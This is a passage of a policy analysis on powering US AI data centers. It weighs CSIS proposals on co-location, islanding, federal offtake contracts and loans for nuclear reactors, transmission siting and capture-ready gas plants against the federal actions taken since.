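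They also wanted emergency approval for high-voltage lines that PJM had endorsed but state permitting was delaying. This was the most ambitious and least developed part of their advice. They did not name a law that would let a president approve a permanent power line over a state's objection. Section 202(c) would be a poor fit because it provides for temporary connections. Elsewhere in the paper, they asked Congress for more authority over such lines, which suggests that existing powers were not enough.

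The administration has sped up permits, but not for all energy sources. Executive Order 14318 left wind and solar off its list, and the AI Action Plan of the same month favored dispatchable plants, which operators can turn up on demand. The plan named enhanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion as the new sources to develop, in line with the geothermal advice. Policy moved the other way on wind and solar. Majkut notes in his chapter that the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 budget law, rapidly phases out their subsidies while keeping those for nuclear power into the 2030s.

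The choice matters because gas made up a small part of the capacity developers were about to build. Majkut reports that at the start of 2025 they expected to add 32.5 GW of solar, 18.2 GW of batteries, 7.7 GW of wind and only 4.4 GW of gas. At PJM's ratings, the solar and wind would supply about 6.8 GW of effective capacity and the gas about 3.4 GW. Other regions use different ratings, but wind and solar would have added more than gas in the near term even by the measure least favorable to them. Gas can add more later in the decade, as ordered turbines arrive.

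The orders to retain plants also did not prioritize Northern Virginia. Only one of the seven plants, in Pennsylvania, is in PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia. A coal plant in Washington State or Florida may help its own region, but it cannot shorten the wait for a data center in Virginia.

### Co-location and private grids

Some developers try to avoid the wait through co-location, building a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. McGeady and colleagues saw no significant policy problem if the plant is new. They worried about co-location at existing nuclear plants, such as Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, where Amazon has built a data center. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, had rejected on narrow technical grounds a plan to expand the direct supply there, but had not set a general policy when the paper came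 out.

Several other nuclear plants in PJM could seek similar deals. Such a deal is the fastest way for a data center to get a large supply of power, since the plant already exists, but it leaves less capacity for everyone else on the grid. If a data center takes the full output of a 1 GW reactor, the grid loses 0.95 GW of effective capacity, and PJM would need about 1.2 GW of new gas plants to replace it.

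The paper suggested a compromise in which the Energy Department could approve such deals case by case, perhaps until 2030, if companies firmly committed to building equivalent new generation. That would prevent a permanent loss of supply, but the reactor's output would leave the grid at once, while a gas plant ordered in March 2025 would not start before 2030 by the paper's own estimate. Customers could face several years of tighter supply and higher prices. Letting the data center take only as much power as new plants had begun to supply would avoid that shortfall, but most of the speed advantage would be lost.

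PJM has since proposed a different way to reward companies that add supply. Hoplamazian reports that PJM wants a registry of large users showing whether each has brought its own generation. In an emergency, PJM could make those that hadn't cut their use or run on backup generators. Unlike the CSIS proposal, this would let a data center connect without adding supply, but its service would be less reliable.

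McGeady and colleagues were more enthusiastic about "islanding," in which a data center and its power plants form a private grid with no outside connection. They wanted the federal government to make clear that FERC would not oversee these grids, and they wanted states to legalize them with light regulation. ExxonMobil had announced 1.5 GW of islanded gas generation with carbon capture.

They argued that islanding poses no risk to the reliability of the public grid. In July 2026, a group of data centers in Northern Virginia abruptly switched to backup power, removing about 3 percent of demand, and the voltage disturbance reached as far as Chicago. The incident supports their argument, because a data center with no connection to the grid has no grid demand to remove.

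Their claim that islanding carries "no financial risk to ratepayers" is too strong. Islanding spares households the cost of connecting a data center to the grid, but private grids still compete with utilities for turbines and gas, which can raise household bills. Majkut reports that turbine prices have doubled, and the March paper itself expects growing use of gas to raise electricity prices eventually.

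### Electricity bills

Majkut has become more certain that data centers will raise household power bills. In January 2025 he called higher bills a potential issue and favored keeping data centers' costs separate. The March paper made protecting existing ratepayers a priority for federal policy. By late 2025 he was writing that new lines and plants for data centers "will cause rate increases for existing power consumers." He gave no figure for the increases.

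The price history he gives is inconclusive. The average US electricity price rose from 8.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2005 to 12.9 cents in 2024, an increase of 59 percent, which is close to general inflation over the period. Between 2019 and 2023, utilities' capital spending rose 50 percent on local distribution and 20 percent on transmission, but fell 40 percent on generation. AI data centers drew only about 4 GW in 2024, so they cannot explain much of a national trend that began earlier.

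PJM offers clearer evidence that demand can raise other people's bills. Capacity prices there reached a record in the last auction before February 2025, as supply tightened and data centers and other users needed more power. A data center that pays for its own power line still adds to regional demand, and when demand pushes up the auction price, all customers share the cost. Only new supply or lower peak use relieves that pressure. In a region with spare capacity, however, a large customer that pays its full costs can lower other customers' bills by covering part of the grid's fixed costs.

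The administration has moved toward Majkut's early position on separating costs. Hoplamazian describes its push for data centers to "bring, buy or build their own power" so that other customers do not pay for it. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, technology companies voluntarily promised to do this. How much the pledge helps households depends on how companies keep it. Building a new plant adds supply, but buying the output of an existing one would raise the same problem as co-location at Susquehanna. State regulators, who set retail rates, would still decide how much of the remaining cost reaches household bills.

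## What federal money and guarantees does Majkut propose?

Majkut wants the Energy Department to be the first customer for new nuclear reactors, so that private lenders and other buyers will follow. He also wants federal money for long-distance power lines and more federal authority to approve their routes. These ideas come from the March 2025 paper by McGeady and colleagues, which also proposed federal backing for sites that combine reactors with data centers. The Trump administration has since offered reactor projects billions of dollars in loans, but it expects technology companies to buy the power.

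### Why rich companies might need help

The hyperscalers can afford electricity at almost any plausible price, but reactors are usually built by utilities, which a single project can ruin financially. The two newest large US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost $32 billion, about $18 billion more than planned. McGeady and colleagues quote the chief executive of Entergy, a utility that runs several reactors, who said a new plant could exceed "the entire balance sheet of the existing company." States that want nuclear power are reluctant to make ratepayers carry that risk. Data center companies could share it by jointly backing several plants, but they have struggled to coordinate.

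A utility can charge one data center for a power plant that serves it, but a high-voltage line benefits many customers, often in several states. Majkut argues in his Aspen chapter that no state has enough reason to pay for benefits that go to its neighbors. States therefore spend on less valuable local lines and neglect the ones between regions.

The case for public money is stronger for transmission lines than for reactors, because most of a reactor's output goes to customers who can pay for it. Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so a hyperscaler could pay far more than the usual price if it were sure of getting the power on time. Still, reactors have some shared benefits, since the first builder pays to train workers and revive suppliers that later builders will use.

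### How anchor offtake would work

"Offtake" is the energy industry's word for buying a project's output. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 lets the Energy Department buy capacity on privately developed power lines before they are built. McGeady and colleagues want Congress to authorize and fund the same approach for reactors:

1. The department signs a contract to buy power from a planned reactor at market rates. It could work with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, or with one of the agencies that sell power from federal dams.
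2. The developer uses the contract to raise money from private lenders, who now know that the plant will have a customer.
3. As construction proceeds, hyperscalers, chip factories and utilities agree to buy power too.
4. The department sells or transfers its share to them, and the plant ends up serving ordinary customers.

McGeady and colleagues set a target of contracts supporting 10 GW of new nuclear construction under way by 2030. The reactors would not be running by then, but at PJM's 95 percent rating for nuclear they would eventually provide 9.5 GW of effective capacity, or 11 to 19 percent of what CSIS expects AI data centers to need in 2030.

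The authors add that the government could share risks with the other parties, but the contracts must not become "a form of cost overrun insurance." They do not say how much risk the government could take on before the contracts became such insurance.

In his own chapter, Majkut kept the purchase contracts and the 10 GW target. He left out the 2030 date, the market-rate requirement and the ban on insuring overruns, but did not reject them.

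### Who would bear the losses?

McGeady and colleagues do not work through what happens when a project fails. Their terms imply roughly this:

| What goes wrong | Who loses under an offtake contract |
|---|---|
| Construction costs more than planned | The developer and its investors |
| The reactor is never finished | The developer and its lenders; the department has no power to buy |
| No other buyers come | The department, if it can resell the power only at a loss |
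| Market prices fall after it signs | The department, until the contract ends or it sells its share |

Suppose the department agrees to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for the output of a 1 GW reactor and can resell it for only $60. A reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so taxpayers would lose $158 million annually. On 10 GW they would lose about $1.6 billion a year.

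Majkut calls the risk to public funds "manageable given robust demand for the resulting power." That is reasonable while AI companies are competing for electricity. But if demand turned out weak, the department would lose money, probably on most of its contracts at once. In CSIS's lowest scenario, the AI investment surge ends early.

A contract at market rates doesn't cover cost overruns, which are what utilities fear. If a developer must pay investors 8 percent of a reactor's cost each year, the capital cost is about $65 per megawatt-hour at Vogtle's original budget and about $148 at its final cost, before fuel and staff. Majkut puts the average US industrial electricity price in June 2022 at $84, including delivery. A market-rate contract could support a reactor built at the planned cost, but lenders know the developer would lose heavily at Vogtle's final cost.

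Anchor offtake therefore depends on later reactors being much cheaper. That may happen, since the design is now complete and Stephen Kuczynski, who oversaw the end of the Vogtle project for its owner, has called the construction risk "exaggerated." A similar plan, rebuilding.tech's *Advancing Nuclear with the Loan Programs Office*, would add more protection by combining federal purchase contracts with $10 billion for low-interest construction loans and another $10 billion in long-term loans for finished plants.

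### Nuclear computation hubs

The March paper proposes some of that extra protection through "nuclear computation hubs." Each hub would have a site suitable for a 2 GW data center and at least 2 GW of reactors. A state energy office, a data center company and a power developer would apply together. The site would need access to high-voltage lines and to other power sources, such as gas or solar with storage, that could run the data center while the reactors were being built.

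McGeady and colleagues would give the chosen hubs:

- federal loan guarantees
- grants for preparing the site before the owners commit to building
- a federal contribution to the cost of connecting power lines
- faster federal permits
- possibly, an Energy Department contract to buy the power

States would plan training for welders, electricians and engineers, and Washington could withhold support until they simplified their own permitting.

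The loan guarantees weaken the promise not to insure cost overruns. If costs rose so far that a hub's owners defaulted, the government would repay the lenders. Taxpayers would then bear part of the overrun even though the purchase contract excluded it.

The model for the hubs was the Energy Department's hydrogen program, which had made slow progress. McGeady and colleagues blame hydrogen's limited profits and expect AI to attract investors much faster. They are probably right about the data centers, which can open on gas power within a few years. The reactors are less certain, because a company that already has enough gas power has less reason to finish an expensive nuclear plant, and the paper proposes no penalty for failing to finish one.

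The government has not created such a program, but parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere. In January 2026 the Energy Department invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. According to the Congressional Research Service, these could include storage and disposal of spent fuel, which the hubs would not have covered. The Savannah River plan is closer to the hubs because it also starts with gas and adds reactors later, but states would have helped lead the hubs.

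### What the government has done for reactors

Trump's nuclear goal is close to the one in the March paper. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14302, which calls for 10 large reactors to be under construction by 2030. That October the Energy Department reached an $80 billion agreement with the owners of Westinghouse, which designed the Vogtle reactors. The government will help finance projects and obtain permits in return for up to 20 percent of future profits, according to Axios' *Westinghouse lands $17.5B loan for nuclear expansion* (2026). Taxpayers would share in any success. Under anchor offtake, they could do so only if the department resold its power at a profit.

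The largest step toward the 10 reactors came in June 2026, when the Department of Energy offered $17.5 billion in loans. The money would buy parts that take a long time to make, such as pressure vessels and steam generators, according to the department's *American Nuclear Supply Chain Loans* (2026). The department would make up to five loans, each for two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, and the 10 reactors would produce 11 GW in total. At each site, Westinghouse and a partner company must commit about $1 billion of their own money before they can borrow. The department thinks ordering early and in bulk could save up to three years. Borrowers must still meet legal, technical and financial requirements before they receive anything.

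These loans help developers buy equipment, whereas anchor offtake would guarantee them a customer. The administration expects the customers to come from the technology industry. Greg Beard, who runs the department's loan office, said that AI companies "are willing to pay more for that power" and that their purchase agreements would support the projects, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Launches $17.5 Billion Nuclear Effort Amid AI Power Demand*. If hyperscalers sign early, the government does not need to be the first customer, but if they wait until construction is well advanced, developers will lack the early commitment that anchor offtake was meant to provide.

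Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, doubts the projects are real enough to justify the loans. He told reporters that the 10 reactors could cost nearly $200 billion and that nobody had signed a contract to build any of them, Construction Dive reports. If the projects fell through, the companies would have to cancel their orders for parts. His estimate is high but not outlandish, since five pairs of reactors at the cost of Vogtle's pair would total $160 billion. If his estimate is right, the loans would cover about 9 percent of the cost.

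The department responds that the parts are interchangeable. "If one utility changes course, another utility can take their place," an official named Kozeracki told GovCIO Media & Research. That protects taxpayers if one company withdraws, but it would do little if AI demand fell and several utilities withdrew together, which is also the main danger for anchor offtake.

Some in Congress want to go further on construction costs. Senator James Risch introduced the ARC Act in February 2026. It would create an Energy Department program that uses federal loan guarantees to reduce cost uncertainty for advanced reactors, according to Congress.wiki's *ARC Act of 2026* (2026). Funkhouser and Sweatman (2026), of the advocacy group Good Energy Collective, call it "a modest federal Treasury bet" that could pay for itself through growth and tax receipts. The bill addresses utilities' worries more directly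 than the CSIS offtake plan, but it may come closer to the overrun insurance that the CSIS authors ruled out.

Ordinary subsidies have not been enough. Acharya (2026) reports in *DOE wants Congress to boost a nuclear tax credit* that a credit for new nuclear projects has had little effect in the four years since Congress created it, and that the Department of Energy wants Congress to strengthen it. This supports the CSIS authors' view that developers need help with risk as well as cost.

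### Old reactors, small reactors and the problem of time

In the near term, federal loans can add nuclear power by restarting or upgrading old reactors. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, a list of measures for data centers up to mid-2026, includes loans of $1.52 billion to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan and $1 billion for the Crane plant in Pennsylvania. Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its power. In October 2026 the department offered Crane's owner, Constellation, another $5 billion to raise the output of 15 existing reactors, according to Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*.

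Raising an existing reactor's output costs less than building a new one. Constellation had earlier planned to spend $800 million to add 0.135 GW at two Illinois plants, or about $6 billion per GW, compared with $14.5 billion per GW at Vogtle. But old reactors can add only a limited amount of power. McGeady and colleagues cite an industry estimate of upwards of 3 GW from such upgrades, though the department is aiming for at least 5 GW. They thought no other closed reactor would be in good enough condition to restart after Palisades, Crane and possibly the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa.

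Crane also best illustrates the complaint that federal aid helps rich companies, since Microsoft could afford to finance the plant itself. Thomas (2026), in *US nuclear restarts*, warns that restart loans could put public money at risk. Constellation has to repay the $1 billion, but taxpayers bear some of the risk of default. Majkut's chapter defends federal purchases as prudent because demand is strong, but it doesn't explain why the companies creating that demand shouldn't take the risk themselves. The market-rate condition in the March paper would at least stop the department from deliberately selling them cheap electricity.

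Smaller reactors may eventually need less support because each one costs less. In December 2025, the department chose TVA and the nuclear company Holtec to share up to $800 million for small reactors in Tennessee and Michigan. By mid-2026, four advanced reactors of various designs had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nuclear Momentum Meets the Megawatt Test* (2026). Their reliability at full power was still unproven.

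None of the new reactors will be ready in time for the data centers now under development. Technology companies are signing power contracts for data centers that will open in 2028 (Camacho, 2026, *Pressure grows for nuclear power to get steel in the ground*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright expects the 10 large reactors to start up in the mid-2030s (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). Restarts can also be delayed. McGeady and colleagues reported that Palisades might return as early as October 2025, but the department still lists its return as upcoming.

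Majkut and his CSIS coauthors accept that nuclear power is slow to build. They expected a new AP1000 reactor to take at least six years even if all went well. They want reactors for the 2030s, when many old coal plants will close and gas may cost more. They note that the United States completed 43 reactors between 1982 and 1991, but most of those workers and suppliers are gone, so the first new plants will probably take longer than the later ones.

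### Power lines and pipelines

The March paper also proposes grid funding that could help sooner. Congress had given the Energy Department $10.5 billion for the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships program. McGeady and colleagues wanted the department to spend what remained on high-voltage lines and substations that would connect data centers faster, and Congress to add more.

They say the department had disbursed $7.6 billion of the $10.5 billion and had $2.4 billion left, but those figures leave $500 million unaccounted for. The discrepancy matters little to their argument, because they considered the remaining money far too small either way.

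The department has since offered $1.9 billion through a program called SPARK. It pays for reconductoring (replacing the wires on existing lines with ones that can carry more power) and other upgrades. This fits the paper's emphasis on speed, since a utility can often upgrade a line without finding a new route. The program does less for places with no suitable line.

McGeady and colleagues at CSIS wanted federal money to "reduce or eliminate ratepayer exposure" to the cost of lines for data centers. The administration, through its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, instead asks technology companies to pay for all the new delivery equipment they require. The pledge is fairer where a line serves one data center, because a grant would mostly save money for the data center's owner. Federal grants make more sense for lines between regions, because their benefits are too widespread to charge to one company.

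Those lines also need permission from every state they cross. The Energy Department can already designate National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors, areas where federal regulators may approve a line. McGeady and colleagues want Congress to extend this system to gas pipelines and let the energy secretary choose projects that serve the president's strategic goals. The government would have to give any project approved this way access to federal money through grants, cheap loans or an anchor contract.

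Their example is the Piedmont Reliability Project, a line through Maryland that PJM has approved but that faces political opposition there. It would help bring power from Pennsylvania, including from the restarted Three Mile Island reactor, to Northern Virginia. People in Maryland would live beside a line built largely for data centers elsewhere. Federal money could keep the cost off their bills but would not restore their say over the route.

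In his chapter, Majkut still combines federal money with federal siting, but only for power lines. He wants one federal agency to approve interstate lines, as FERC already does for interstate gas pipelines. This proposal is clearer than the March plan. Pipelines already have a federal route to approval, so that plan would mainly have given them subsidies and faster permits.

The Energy Department's list of data center measures includes Wright's October 2025 directive that FERC consider reforms to how large electricity users connect to the transmission system, but no new transmission corridor. The reforms could shorten the wait for a data center near an existing line, but they would not get a new line built across Maryland.

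### Capture-ready gas and carbon accounting

Writing alone, Majkut added two climate proposals that are not in the March paper. He wants developers to design new gas plants so that owners can add carbon capture later. A "capture-ready" plant would have room for the equipment, a layout that suits the pipes, and plans for the extra water and power. Its owner would also try to build near places where carbon dioxide could be transported or stored. Federal and state governments would encourage this by making it a condition of faster permits and other incentives.

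This is a compromise between Biden's order, which allowed gas only with carbon capture, and the March paper, which did not call for capture. Majkut argues that capture equipment, pipelines and regulations are not ready for wide use, so requiring capture now would delay plants that data centers need. The summary of Majkut's chapter calls readiness "a low-cost hedge." But a capture-ready plant emits as much as any other gas plant until someone installs the equipment. Majkut sets no deadline for installing it and relies on existing tax credits as the incentive.

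Such a hedge may be needed more than his emissions estimate suggests. He calculates that the mix of plants developers planned to add in 2025 would emit 75 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour over their lifetimes, 80 percent less than today's grid. But gas made up only 7 percent of that planned capacity. McGeady and colleagues cite a survey showing that more than 70 GW of new gas plants are possible, so later additions could emit considerably more per kilowatt-hour.

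The Trump administration has promoted gas without adopting Majkut's condition. Executive Order 14318 offers faster permits to gas plants that serve data centers, whether or not the plants could capture carbon later. The repeal of federal limits on power plant emissions also removed one reason for owners to plan for carbon capture.

His other addition is a national standard for carbon accounting, a shared method for measuring the emissions from making a product. It concerns exporters more than data centers. The European Union is starting to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, and Britain plans to follow in 2027. Majkut argues that many American products would do well under such rules, especially against Chinese ones, but that exporters need credible emissions figures to prove it. He wants the Energy and Commerce departments to develop the standard.

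This connects to AI because factories and data centers share the same electricity supply. If the country meets new demand by burning more coal and gas, its exports become more carbon-intensive and could face higher charges abroad. A standard would make that cost visible, but on its own it would not give data center developers a reason to choose cleaner power.
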